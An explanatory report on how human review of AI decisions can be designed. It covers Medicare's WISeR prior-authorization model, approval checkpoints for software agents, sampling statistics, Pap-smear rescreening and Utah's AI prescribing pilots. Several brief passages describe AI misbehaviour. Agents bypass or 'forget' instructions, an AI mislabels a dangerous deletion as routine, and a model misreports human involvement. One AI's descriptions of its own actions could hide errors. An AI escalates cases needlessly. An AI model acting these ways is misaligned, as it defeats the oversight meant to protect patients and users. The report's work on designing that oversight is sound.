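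Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began testing a similar rule in six states in 2026. Under its WISeR model, private companies use AI to help check requests for certain services. According to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026), a doctor can request authorization in advance, or provide the service and have the company check the claim before Medicare pays. If the company affirms the request in advance, Medicare will generally pay. If it does not, Medicare's contractor will deny the claim, and the doctor can appeal. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every decision not to affirm.

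The companies make money from denials because their payment depends on the savings from requests that Medicare did not pay for, calculated from the average past cost of each service, according to National Law Review. CMS has tried to offset this incentive. A company earns nothing for a denial if the doctor resubmits the request and gets it affirmed within 120 days, and if a company makes inaccurate decisions, CMS can withhold payment or remove the company from the programme. Doctors may resubmit as often as they like and may ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise, according to AAO-HNS, an association of ear, nose and throat surgeons.

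These safeguards make a wrongful denial easier to reverse, but only if the doctor tries again. If the doctor gives up, the company can still profit from the mistake. Human review is supposed to catch such mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether the reviewing clinician's pay or workload depends on how many denials stand.

#### How far the denial laws reach

State laws on insurance denials do not protect everyone with private coverage. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state rules for employer health plans, and Monahan notes that ERISA offers patients only limited remedies. A December 2025 executive order also seeks to override most state regulation of AI, according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026).

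Insurers say the practice these laws address does not happen. Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", according to WUSF, while the company faces a lawsuit over how it denies claims. His statement could be accurate and AI could still have a large influence, if software approves the easy requests and clinicians quickly reject most of the rest. Washington State's law will give regulators some evidence by requiring insurers to report the percentage of their denials that AI aided. Regulators would learn more if insurers also had to report how often clinicians disagreed with the AI.

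### Irreversible actions by software agents

A software agent can take hundreds of actions in the time a clinician needs to read one file, so a person cannot approve them all. IMDA's framework recommends human approval at selected checkpoints:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments
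- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything that the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain price

The framework is guidance, and organisations decide where to put the checkpoints. One of its examples is Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent can read files without approval but must ask before it edits them, runs commands or contacts other computers. An approval to edit files lasts for one session. An approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, so if the agent runs that command 400 times, a person may have reviewed it only once. The operator should count that as one reviewed action out of 400, unless the later uses are identical.

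Approval requests also have to make sense to the person who receives them. CodeBuddy translates complex commands into plain language, for example by explaining that a command will copy a database and leave the original unchanged. This helps users who can't read the command, but they then rely on the AI's description of its own action, and an inaccurate description could hide a mistake in the command.

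Requiring a person to approve every irreversible action might take few approvals. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about one in 125. That average probably doesn't apply to every agent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that answers customers by looking up an order, checking a policy, drafting a reply and sending it would take an irreversible action, sending the reply, in one call out of four.

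We also can't tell from the 0.8% figure how many irreversible actions happened without a person, because Anthropic did not publish the overlap between the two groups. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls in the most complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest. The real figures may be lower, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

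Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action because it expects such rules to add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer approval requirements, but its objection is reasonable for file edits and other actions that people can undo. The objection is much less persuasive for a payment or a deletion, which may finish before anyone monitoring the agent can stop it. A minimum review requirement limited to such actions would leave the other 124 of every 125 actions to monitoring.

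### Where floors go wrong

#### Many small actions

A floor based on the size of each action can miss harm that builds up over many small actions. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval. It misreads a policy and loses $100,000 by issuing 500 wrong refunds of $200 each, none of which needed approval. The formula put the value of reviewing a $200 decision at 16 cents because it treated each error as separate, but here one misreading caused all 500.

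The operator can reduce this risk by limiting totals as well as single actions. Once the day's refunds reach $5,000, the next one could need approval. A person could also review the plan for the whole batch. If the plan has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong throughout, that review is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $80. IMDA recommends similar measures, including limits on how often an agent can use a tool and human editing of its plans. Limits on totals work best for money. Totals are harder to define for, say, small disclosures of personal data that are harmless separately but identify someone when combined, especially if agents at different companies make them.

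#### Misclassification by the AI

Mandatory review doesn't cover a dangerous decision that the AI labels as routine. If the AI mislabels a share *m* of the decisions that require review, and reviewers detect a share *d* of the errors in the decisions they see, they catch only *d* × (1 − *m*) of the errors. With a detection rate of 80% and 10% of decisions mislabelled, that is 72%. The true figure is probably lower, because the AI is likely to mislabel the same decisions it gets wrong. For example, an agent that confuses a live customer database with a test copy may delete the live one and label the deletion as routine.

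Wherever possible, software outside the model should determine which actions need review, rather than the AI itself. For example, it can require approval for every use of the delete tool, regardless of how the agent rates the action. IMDA recommends such system-level controls for higher-risk actions, because agents may bypass or "forget" instructions in a prompt. It also recommends blocking new kinds of action until someone has written an approval policy for them. The denial laws suit this approach because an insurer's software can easily recognise a denial without judging how serious the case is.

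Fixed rules can miss the context, though. In one of CodeBuddy's examples, a user has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, and the agent later adds an instruction that writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy's monitoring can then require fresh approval. This suggests a workable arrangement in which fixed rules set the minimum list of decisions a person must review, and the AI may add to that list but never remove anything from it.

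#### Classes that are too wide

Every extra decision that requires review takes reviewers' time from the others. Suppose an operator requires review of so many minor actions that overloaded reviewers recognise only 20% of errors instead of 80%. Reviewing a $50,000 decision is then worth $10, less than its $15 cost, although it was worth more than its cost before the minor actions were added.

The operator can exempt decisions from prior review if their likely loss is far below the break-even point. It can also make some actions reversible by holding outgoing emails for an hour, moving deleted files to a recoverable folder and scheduling payments for the next day. Many of those actions then no longer need prior review, but someone still has to check them during the waiting period, or mistakes will take effect anyway. For the few actions that are both severe and hard to review, a ban like Dayos's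 may be less of a burden than a long approval queue.

#### Delay

Waiting for a reviewer has a cost in every case, including the 999 in 1,000 that the AI decided correctly. If the delay costs *w* on average, prior review is worthwhile only when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c* + *w*. In the $50,000 example, prior review stops being worthwhile once the average delay costs more than $25. If people can undo 90% of the loss, retrospective review becomes the better choice once the average delay costs more than about $4. Emergency care is the clearest case in which waiting can do more harm than the error.

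Rules can limit the delay or exempt urgent decisions. California gives insurers five business days to decide an ordinary request once they have the information they need, and 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. WISeR excludes emergency services and other services where delay would pose a substantial risk, according to a notice posted by Warren County, New Jersey.

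The system also needs a default for when no reviewer is available. IMDA recommends denying the action, which is sensible if the action is deleting something but dangerous if it is sounding a fire alarm. A better default is whichever option does less permanent harm. For example, a bank's AI could freeze a card as soon as it suspects theft, but let a person decide whether to close the customer's account.

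## How large a random sample of routine decisions must be

Prior review of irreversible and high-harm decisions does not cover routine ones, which are usually the great majority. Operators can estimate how often the AI gets these wrong by reviewing a random sample. The few rules that set a sample size usually state it as a percentage, but how much operators can learn depends mostly on the number of cases reviewed. A 1% sample of a million decisions contains 10,000 cases and reveals far more about rare errors than a 10% sample of 1,000 decisions, which contains only 100.

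### The chance of seeing a rare error

If each decision has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all *n* are right. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in one routine decision in 1,000 and, for simplicity, that reviewers recognise every error they see. Three operators use this AI, and each reviews a random 10% of its decisions:

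| Decisions a month | Cases reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one serious error | Upper bound on the error rate if reviewers see none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.06% |

The smallest operator finds no serious errors in about nine months out of ten. The largest finds about five in an average month, but about 45 others go unreviewed. The largest operator therefore knows far more about its AI than the smallest does, though its customers are no better protected.

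The last column uses the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This bound is the error rate *p* at which a sample of *n* cases would contain no errors only 5% of the time, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small *p* this gives $np \approx -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. For the smallest operator, a month in which reviewers find no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, which is 30 times the true rate.

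Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 decisions takes about 3,000 reviews that find no serious error. An operator that reviews 10% of its decisions needs two and a half years to collect that many if it is the smallest, and its model will probably have changed by then. The largest operator needs 18 days at the same rate. An operator with a million decisions a month could complete the 3,000 reviews in one month by reviewing 0.3% of its decisions.

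Even a good system can fail this test, because a single error raises the upper bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or one in 630 for 3,000 reviews. An AI with a true rate of one serious error in 2,000 would get through 3,000 reviews without an error only about 22% of the time, and one with a rate of one in 10,000 about 74% of the time. An operator that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either a larger sample or an AI much better than the target.

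Common faults take far fewer reviews to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for AI-written research to check that they understand it. If a quarter of such audits would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, the same chance requires about 4,600 random reviews.

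The percentage of decisions reviewed starts to matter when the sample is a large share of a small total, since someone who has reviewed 900 of 1,000 decisions is unsure about only the remaining 100. The formula assumes that cases are independent. If an operator draws 300 tool calls from 10 agent sessions, and calls in the same session tend to go wrong together, the sample may give little more information than 10 cases would. Drawing the 300 calls from 300 different sessions avoids most of the problem.

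### Dividing the sample between groups

A sample drawn from all decisions at once will contain few cases from small groups. Stratified sampling means dividing the decisions into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 routine decisions a month and can review 500 of them:

| Group | Decisions | Expected error rate | Reviews at a flat 5% | Reviews by size × variability | The same, with a minimum of 60 |
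|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 8,000 | 1% | 400 | 285 | 262 |
| New claims | 1,800 | 10% | 90 | 193 | 178 |
| Claims with translated documents | 200 | 10% | 10 | 22 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The "size × variability" column gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. It allocates reviews by the formula

$$n_k = n \times \frac{N_k s_k}{\sum_j N_j s_j}, \qquad s_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

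where $n$ is the total number of reviews, $N_k$ is the size of group *k*, $p_k$ is its expected error rate and $s_k$ measures how much the outcomes vary within it. Nearly all renewals are correct, so each further review of one adds little information. New claims vary more, and the office samples them at over three times the rate. With the expected error rates in the table, a flat 5% would estimate the overall rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and this allocation to within 1.2. To match that precision with a flat rate, the office would need about 665 reviews instead of 500.

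Neither method samples enough of the 200 translated claims. If the AI gets one in ten of them wrong, a monthly sample of 10 will contain no errors about one month in three. The office therefore sets a minimum number of reviews for each group. Sixty reviews with no errors would show that the group's error rate was below about 5%, and moving these reviews from the larger groups barely reduces overall precision. Minimums matter most for groups that an AI might treat worse than others, because a small group's errors barely change the overall error rate.

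The formula requires expected error rates, which are unknown for a new system. The office can start with guesses and revise them as results come in. The formula also counts every error equally. If some errors cause much larger losses than others, the office can use the variability of the loss instead of the variability of the error.

Because the groups now have different sampling rates, the office has to weight the results. Suppose reviewers find 3 errors among the 262 renewals, 18 among the 178 new claims and 6 among the 60 translated claims, a raw error rate of 5.4%. Each reviewed renewal represents about 31 decisions, each new claim about 10 and each translated claim about 3.3. Counting each error that many times gives about 294 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 2.9%. The office can do this only if it recorded each group's sampling rate when it drew the sample.

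*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weighting to single decisions. In its simplest method, an expert reviews every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold and spot-checks each of the others with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, an error found in a spot check counts as 20, because on average about 19 others like it went unreviewed. The method uses these weighted errors to adjust the threshold and keep the share of the AI's errors that escape review close to a target.

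Their guarantee also shows how little weighting can do when errors are rare. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n_T}$$

where *γ* is the spot-check probability, *η* is the step size for adjusting the threshold and $n_T$ is the expected number of errors the AI has made so far. With 5% spot checks, the second term alone is $20/n_T$. After 2,000 errors it is one percentage point, but after 20 errors it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. An AI that errs once in 1,000 decisions takes two million decisions to make 2,000 errors. Gibbs and colleagues offer a different error measure for such cases, and their proof assumes that the expert corrects every error, which is optimistic.

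### How long a fault goes unnoticed

The percentage matters more when a system that has been working well develops a fault. Suppose a model update makes some decisions wrong, and people review a random share *f* of decisions as the AI makes them. Each wrong decision has a chance *f* of reaching a reviewer, so on average the AI makes 1/*f* wrong decisions up to and including the first one a reviewer sees. That is 10 wrong decisions if people review 10%, and 100 if they review 1%, regardless of the size of the system or how rare the fault is. With bad luck, it can be about three times as many.

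The number of days before a reviewer sees the fault depends on how many decisions the operator makes. With 10% review, about 1,000 decisions pass on average before that happens. An operator that makes 50,000 decisions a month makes that many in about 14 hours, while one that makes 1,000 a month takes a month.

Those figures assume continuous review. If the larger operator's reviewers look at their sample only once a month, a fault that starts mid-month affects about 25,000 decisions before anyone looks, and 250 of them are wrong. Reviewing the same number of cases in weekly batches takes no more work and reduces the typical number of wrong decisions to about 60. A rule that sets the sample size but not how often people review it therefore leaves out much of what protects the public.

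A single error is enough to reveal a fault only if errors are normally absent. If a fault raises the error rate from 2% to 4%, reviewers will see familiar-looking errors slightly more often. They need about 400 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 100 reviews a month, that takes four months, during which the fault causes about 80 additional wrong decisions. At 5,000 reviews a month, it takes two or three days.

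When reviewers find a fault, someone has to deal with the decisions that passed before they found it. eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, the federal rules on how US laboratories test specimens, generally requires laboratories to test materials with known expected results, called controls, on every day that they test patients' specimens. If a control fails, the laboratory must re-evaluate all patient results back to the last acceptable run. An AI operator could do the same by running test cases with known answers. Testing daily would leave it at most about a day's decisions to recheck, rather than the 50,000 it might have if it tested monthly.

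### The 10% rule for cervical smears

US laboratories have decades of experience reviewing a fixed percentage of cervical smears, or Pap tests. A trained screener first searches each slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. According to Koss (1989), in *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection*, a smear holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells, and careful screening takes at least five minutes. If the screener misses an abnormality, the patient receives a normal result and usually has no symptoms that would prompt anyone to question it.

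#### Where the 10% came from

The 10% figure is older than the law that now governs it. Koss reports that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, required laboratories to rescreen 10% of negative smears to get a licence for interstate business. In 1987, articles in *The Wall Street Journal* questioned the competence of smear laboratories and blamed missed cancers on excessive workloads (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2009). Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year. The statute, *42 USC 263a*, requires regulators to set criteria for rescreening, such as random checks of benign slides and focused checks of high-risk groups. It gives no percentage, so regulators chose the 10% in today's regulation. They seem to have carried over the older licence condition rather than calculated a sample size.

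#### How laboratories choose the slides

Under the older condition, laboratories decided which smears to rescreen. Koss objected that they could take consecutive slides or use unspecified criteria, and that a rescreen with no abnormal findings might provide no information about a laboratory's performance. The current regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, is stricter and requires laboratories to select cases randomly from the total caseload, including some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced screener must finish the review before the laboratory reports the result, so the review keeps some errors out of the reported results as well as measuring them.

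Mixing random and high-risk cases makes the results harder to interpret. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* explains that only random rescreening can give a laboratory's false-negative rate, the share of abnormal smears it reads as negative.

New York State also stratifies by screener, requiring laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the negative slides each one reads (Wadsworth Center, 2021). If the 10% minimum applied only to the laboratory's total, a laboratory could meet it while hardly checking its weakest screener.

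Even when a laboratory rescreens 10% of each person's work, differences between screeners are hard to see. Suppose a screener reads 10,000 negatives a year, somewhat below the 12,000 cases that Koss considered a reasonable limit. The regulation requires the laboratory to reassess each screener's workload limit every six months, and in that time it rescreens about 500 of these negatives. If 0.6% of the negatives are really abnormal, the laboratory will find three on average. If another screener misses twice as many, the laboratory will still find three or fewer in that screener's sample about 15% of the time.

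#### What rescreening finds

A laboratory can miss a large share of abnormal smears even when few of its negative results are wrong. In CDC's worked example, a laboratory examines 1,000 smears, finds 20 abnormal ones and misses five others. Only 0.5% of its 980 negative results are wrong, but it has missed five of the 25 abnormal smears, a false-negative rate of 20%. CDC considers any rate above 20% a possible sign of a problem.

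A 10% sample would probably not reveal this. The laboratory would rescreen 98 of the 980 negatives, with a 59% chance of including none of the five missed cases. On average, the sample would include half a missed case, so even a perfect rescreener would lower the false-negative rate only from 20% to 18%. The samples become informative only after the laboratory combines results from many such batches.

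Larger studies give more precise estimates. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists one university laboratory where a random rescreen of 2,124 negative slides found 0.2% abnormal, or about four slides. An independent laboratory that rescreened more than a million negative slides over 15 years found 0.3% to 0.7% abnormal. In Thailand, *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing* describes a 10% random rescreen of 330,075 smears at 124 laboratories over five years. Reviewers found 0.63% abnormal and another 1.82% unsatisfactory. The studies do not all define abnormal the same way, so small differences between their results mean little.

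Targeted reviews find many more errors per slide than random ones. At a state laboratory in CDC's list, reviewers found abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample of negative slides, 1.5% of negative slides from a high-risk population and 13.6% of earlier negative slides from patients who later had a serious diagnosis. Reviewing the last group corrects the most mistakes per hour, but its rate can't be used as the laboratory's overall error rate.

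Other countries have preferred a brief look at every negative smear. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that experts recommended a 60-second rescreen of all smears read as negative or inadequate, rather than a full second reading of 10% of the negatives, because the rescreen was as sensitive in preventing false negatives. For 1,000 negatives, the rescreen takes about 1,000 minutes, while fully rereading 100 of them at five minutes each takes 500. But the rescreen catches more errors as long as its detection rate is more than a tenth of the full reading's. According to *Rapid prescreen of cervical liquid-based cytology preparations*, rapid methods are used in Europe and Canada but not accepted in the United States.

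Federal inspectors combine a percentage with a minimum count. According to CDC's 1997 account, contractors who inspected a laboratory rescreened at least 0.1% of its annual volume and never fewer than 100 specimens, including some from every screener and pathologist. The minimum raised the sample above 0.1% for laboratories with fewer than 100,000 smears a year, but 100 specimens are still few. If 0.5% of results are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no errors about 61% of the time. Inspectors could extend the review if they found substantial discrepancies.

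An operator that responds to a sample with too many errors by reviewing everything may learn little more about its error rate. After an inspection found serious deficiencies at a Rhode Island hospital in 1993, the hospital rescreened almost 30,000 smears and found that its laboratory had read 99.4% of them correctly. A random sample of 3,000 would have put the error rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.9%. CDC calls complete rescreening "rarely productive" and prefers to offer patients a new test. But a sample would have identified only about a tenth of the patients with wrong results, so the choice depends on whether the hospital can find and help the others another way.

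### When a sample shows that a floor is too narrow

Under the smear rules, a laboratory's technical supervisor must confirm every smear that a screener reads as abnormal, but only 10% of the negatives get a second look. In *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, screeners at a Montreal laboratory gave 51,792 routine smears an additional quick look to measure how many abnormalities each colleague missed, while smears from high-risk clinics always went to a pathologist. In both systems, checking routine cases can reveal some that should have gone to the more senior reviewer.

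Reviewers of AI decisions should therefore record whether each sampled decision was really routine, as well as whether it was right. Suppose a reviewer finds that one of the benefits office's 262 sampled renewals stopped a person's only income, a decision that the office's rules reserve for prior review. Each sampled renewal represents about 31, so the AI may have let through about 31 such decisions that month. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one case, and the 95% upper bound is about 145.

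The false-negative formula for smears converts this into a misclassification rate. If the AI correctly sent 100 such decisions to prior review, it missed an estimated 31 of 131, or 24%, and the true share could be well over half. The office should act on the first find. It can list every payment that the AI stopped for someone with no other recorded income, have people check them all, and require prior review whenever that feature appears again. Similarly, laboratories that find a high-grade abnormality or cancer must re-examine all of the patient's available normal smears from the previous five years.

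A high error rate can also justify widening the floor, even if the AI classified every decision correctly. In the example, the AI got about 10% of the new claims wrong. At that error rate, and with the review cost and detection rate used earlier, the office could extend the floor to new claims where a mistake would cost more than about $190 and keep sampling the rest.

Finding no errors in a sample of routine decisions does not justify narrowing the floor, the class of decisions that humans must always review, because the sample includes floor decisions only if they were misclassified as routine. Evidence for narrowing the floor has to come from the mandatory reviews, including how often reviewers find the AI wrong and how bad the consequences would have been.

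## How the reviewed share changes as a system builds a record

An operator can lower its review rate once reviewers find few enough errors, using a threshold it sets in advance. Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan of this kind in 1943 for goods coming off a production line. Inspectors check every item until *i* items in a row are free of defects, then check only a random fraction *f*. When they find a defect, they return to checking every item until they have another clean run of *i*.

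### How Dodge's plan sets the inspected share

Suppose each item has a chance *p* of being defective. A run of *i* items is clean with probability $(1-p)^i$, and a spell of full inspection lasts

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^i}{p(1-p)^i}$$

items on average. A spell of sampling lasts $1/(fp)$ items on average, of which inspectors check $1/p$. Dividing the items they check in both spells by all the items in both gives the average fraction inspected:

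$$F = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

With *i* = 50 and *f* = 10%, the plan works out as follows:

| Defect rate | Items checked before sampling starts | Items made before full inspection returns | Average share inspected | Undetected defects, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 | 10,000 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 2% | 87 | 500 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 240 | 200 | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 100 | 96% | 0.4% |

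The factory doesn't need to know its defect rate. Inspectors soon move a good line to sampling and mostly leave it there, but they keep returning a bad line to full inspection. This keeps the average share of undetected defects at or below about 2.2% of all items, provided that inspectors fix or remove every defect they find.

Reviewers could follow the same plan for AI decisions, but several of its assumptions would fail. Dodge's formula assumes that inspectors recognise every defect. If reviewers recognise only 40% of errors, an AI that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong only 2% of the time. Because they find fewer errors, they review 23% of decisions instead of 59%. About 4.5% of all decisions then take effect with an uncorrected error, which is double the plan's ceiling.

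The formula also assumes that the defect rate is steady and that defects are unrelated. A model update can suddenly change an AI's error rate. An AI may also get the same kind of case wrong every time, so fifty correct renewals of blood-pressure pills are little evidence that it will renew blood thinners correctly.

The plan also treats a scratch the same as a crack. A run of 50 without an error gives little evidence about rare, dangerous errors. An inspector can often test a part before it leaves the factory, but a doctor may approve a prescription and learn only weeks later that it harmed the patient.

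### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has written staged review into its contracts with AI companies. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a professional regulator can agree to waive a state rule for one company's product, initially for up to 12 months. The first clinical agreement lets an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system verifies the patient's identity and prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must refer complex cases to a physician.

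The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, though its heading still says "draft". Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

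Dodge's inspectors reduce their checks after a run without defects, whereas the signed agreement bases reductions on the number of patients. It lists performance measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how many requests the AI approves, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It also doesn't require the 5–10% reviewed in the final phase to be a random sample.

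*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that draws on Politico's January 2026 reporting, says doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, after which the AI handles that class autonomously. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the same threshold, followed by random sampling of about 10%. Neither account mentions the 1,000 patients whose renewals physicians must check afterwards.

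The signed text doesn't include the threshold for each class, but the state has since adopted something close to it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ), the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, and each medication group now advances after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must also approve the move to the second phase. The FAQ doesn't date the change, and its description of the original rule doesn't quite match the signed text, which counts patients rather than prescriptions.

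The new threshold improves review of less common drugs. If 3% of renewals were for blood thinners, the first 250 prescriptions would include only seven or eight of them. Physicians now review 250 from each group before it advances. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups match those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in all. The groups may still be too broad. The list puts aspirin in the same class as rivaroxaban, a more powerful blood thinner, so most of that class's 250 prescriptions could be for aspirin.

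#### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest overly cautious.

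Out of every 100 requests, physicians therefore accepted about 66 renewals and questioned six or seven that the AI would have sent to a pharmacy. Another 28 were escalations, about nine of them unnecessary. If every questioned renewal counts as a defect, physicians would need an average of about 1,230 reviews to get 50 agreements in a row under Dodge's plan with the settings above. In the long run, they would review about 93% of recommended renewals.

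That is probably too strict, because a doctor who asks for a blood test hasn't necessarily found a mistake. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. According to the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they did with each other, and an independent evaluation had begun.

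The reviewers were probably Doctronic's own physicians. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires licensed physicians but does not require them to be independent of the company, and it calls for Doctronic to report trends that its "in-house" physicians observe. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's new dizzy spells, the physician might not have known about them either and would then have agreed with the AI.

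The results also give a rough idea of coverage in the final phase. If the AI still escalated 28% of requests and physicians sampled 5–10% of the rest, people would review 32–35% of all requests. Without the unnecessary escalations, coverage would fall to about 23–27% at the same sampling rates. TechTarget reports that the state is in no hurry to reduce escalations and regards overcaution as appropriate in a new system.

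#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical assessment of the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

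State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the design, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They described the final phase as random sampling, a clearer description than the one in the signed text. Doctronic also pointed to physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase, in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

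This reply answers the objection only for the first phase, since renewals without a physician's prior check begin in the second. How often physicians and the AI agree can't fully answer it either. A physician and an AI could reasonably agree to renew a drug for 90 days eight times in a row, and the patient could still spend two years on a drug that someone should have replaced. The agreement's limit on refills without a clinician visit protects against this better than checking each renewal does.

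The state confirmed in April 2026 that the pilot was in its first phase, and the office's later FAQ doesn't report a move to the second. The agreement's original term ran until October 2026. The office says renewal isn't automatic and that it has to decide whether to continue.

### How the later pilots compare

Utah's next agreement, with Legion Health, covers a narrow set of psychiatric drugs, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April. It has the same phases as Doctronic's but adds minimum rates of agreement between the AI and physicians. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI must reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review before renewal, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review after renewal. After that, a random sample is reviewed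 each month.

The agreement with Nolla Health goes beyond renewals to first prescriptions. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla's app has assessed adults' acne from photographs and medical histories and prescribed creams and gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in pilots of this type, two independent Utah physicians must at first approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The company can apply to move to weekly retrospective review only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", which are rules that block or escalate a case, for example when the patient is pregnant or under 18. In the last stage, physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

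Reports differ on how many patients each stage covers. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* give 100 patients for the first stage and 400 for the second. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives 500 for the second stage, with daily reviews, followed by weekly checks of a sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser also puts the second stage at about 500. The 500 may be the total for both stages. HealthDay's account of weekly and then monthly review matches the state's.

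| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every decision | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Retrospective review of every decision | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly (some reports give 500) |
| Review after that | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
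| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

August AI, which plans to refill prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, had not started its pilot by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. It will need written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, HealthDay reports. It therefore won't be able to reduce oversight just by reaching a certain number of patients.

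Nolla also met the medical board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. That makes Nolla's agreement rate somewhat more credible than one produced entirely by a company's own staff.

### What a pass mark shows

A 95% pass mark is imprecise when applied to only 100 cases. If physicians agree with 95 of an AI's first 100 prescriptions, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. An AI with a true rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time. Nolla claims a rate of just over 96% from earlier real-world cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The state refers to evidence from "hundreds of cases", which would narrow the range. With 285 agreements in 300 cases, for example, the range is about 92% to 97%. But the first stage reportedly has only 100 patients, so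 they would have to provide several cases each.

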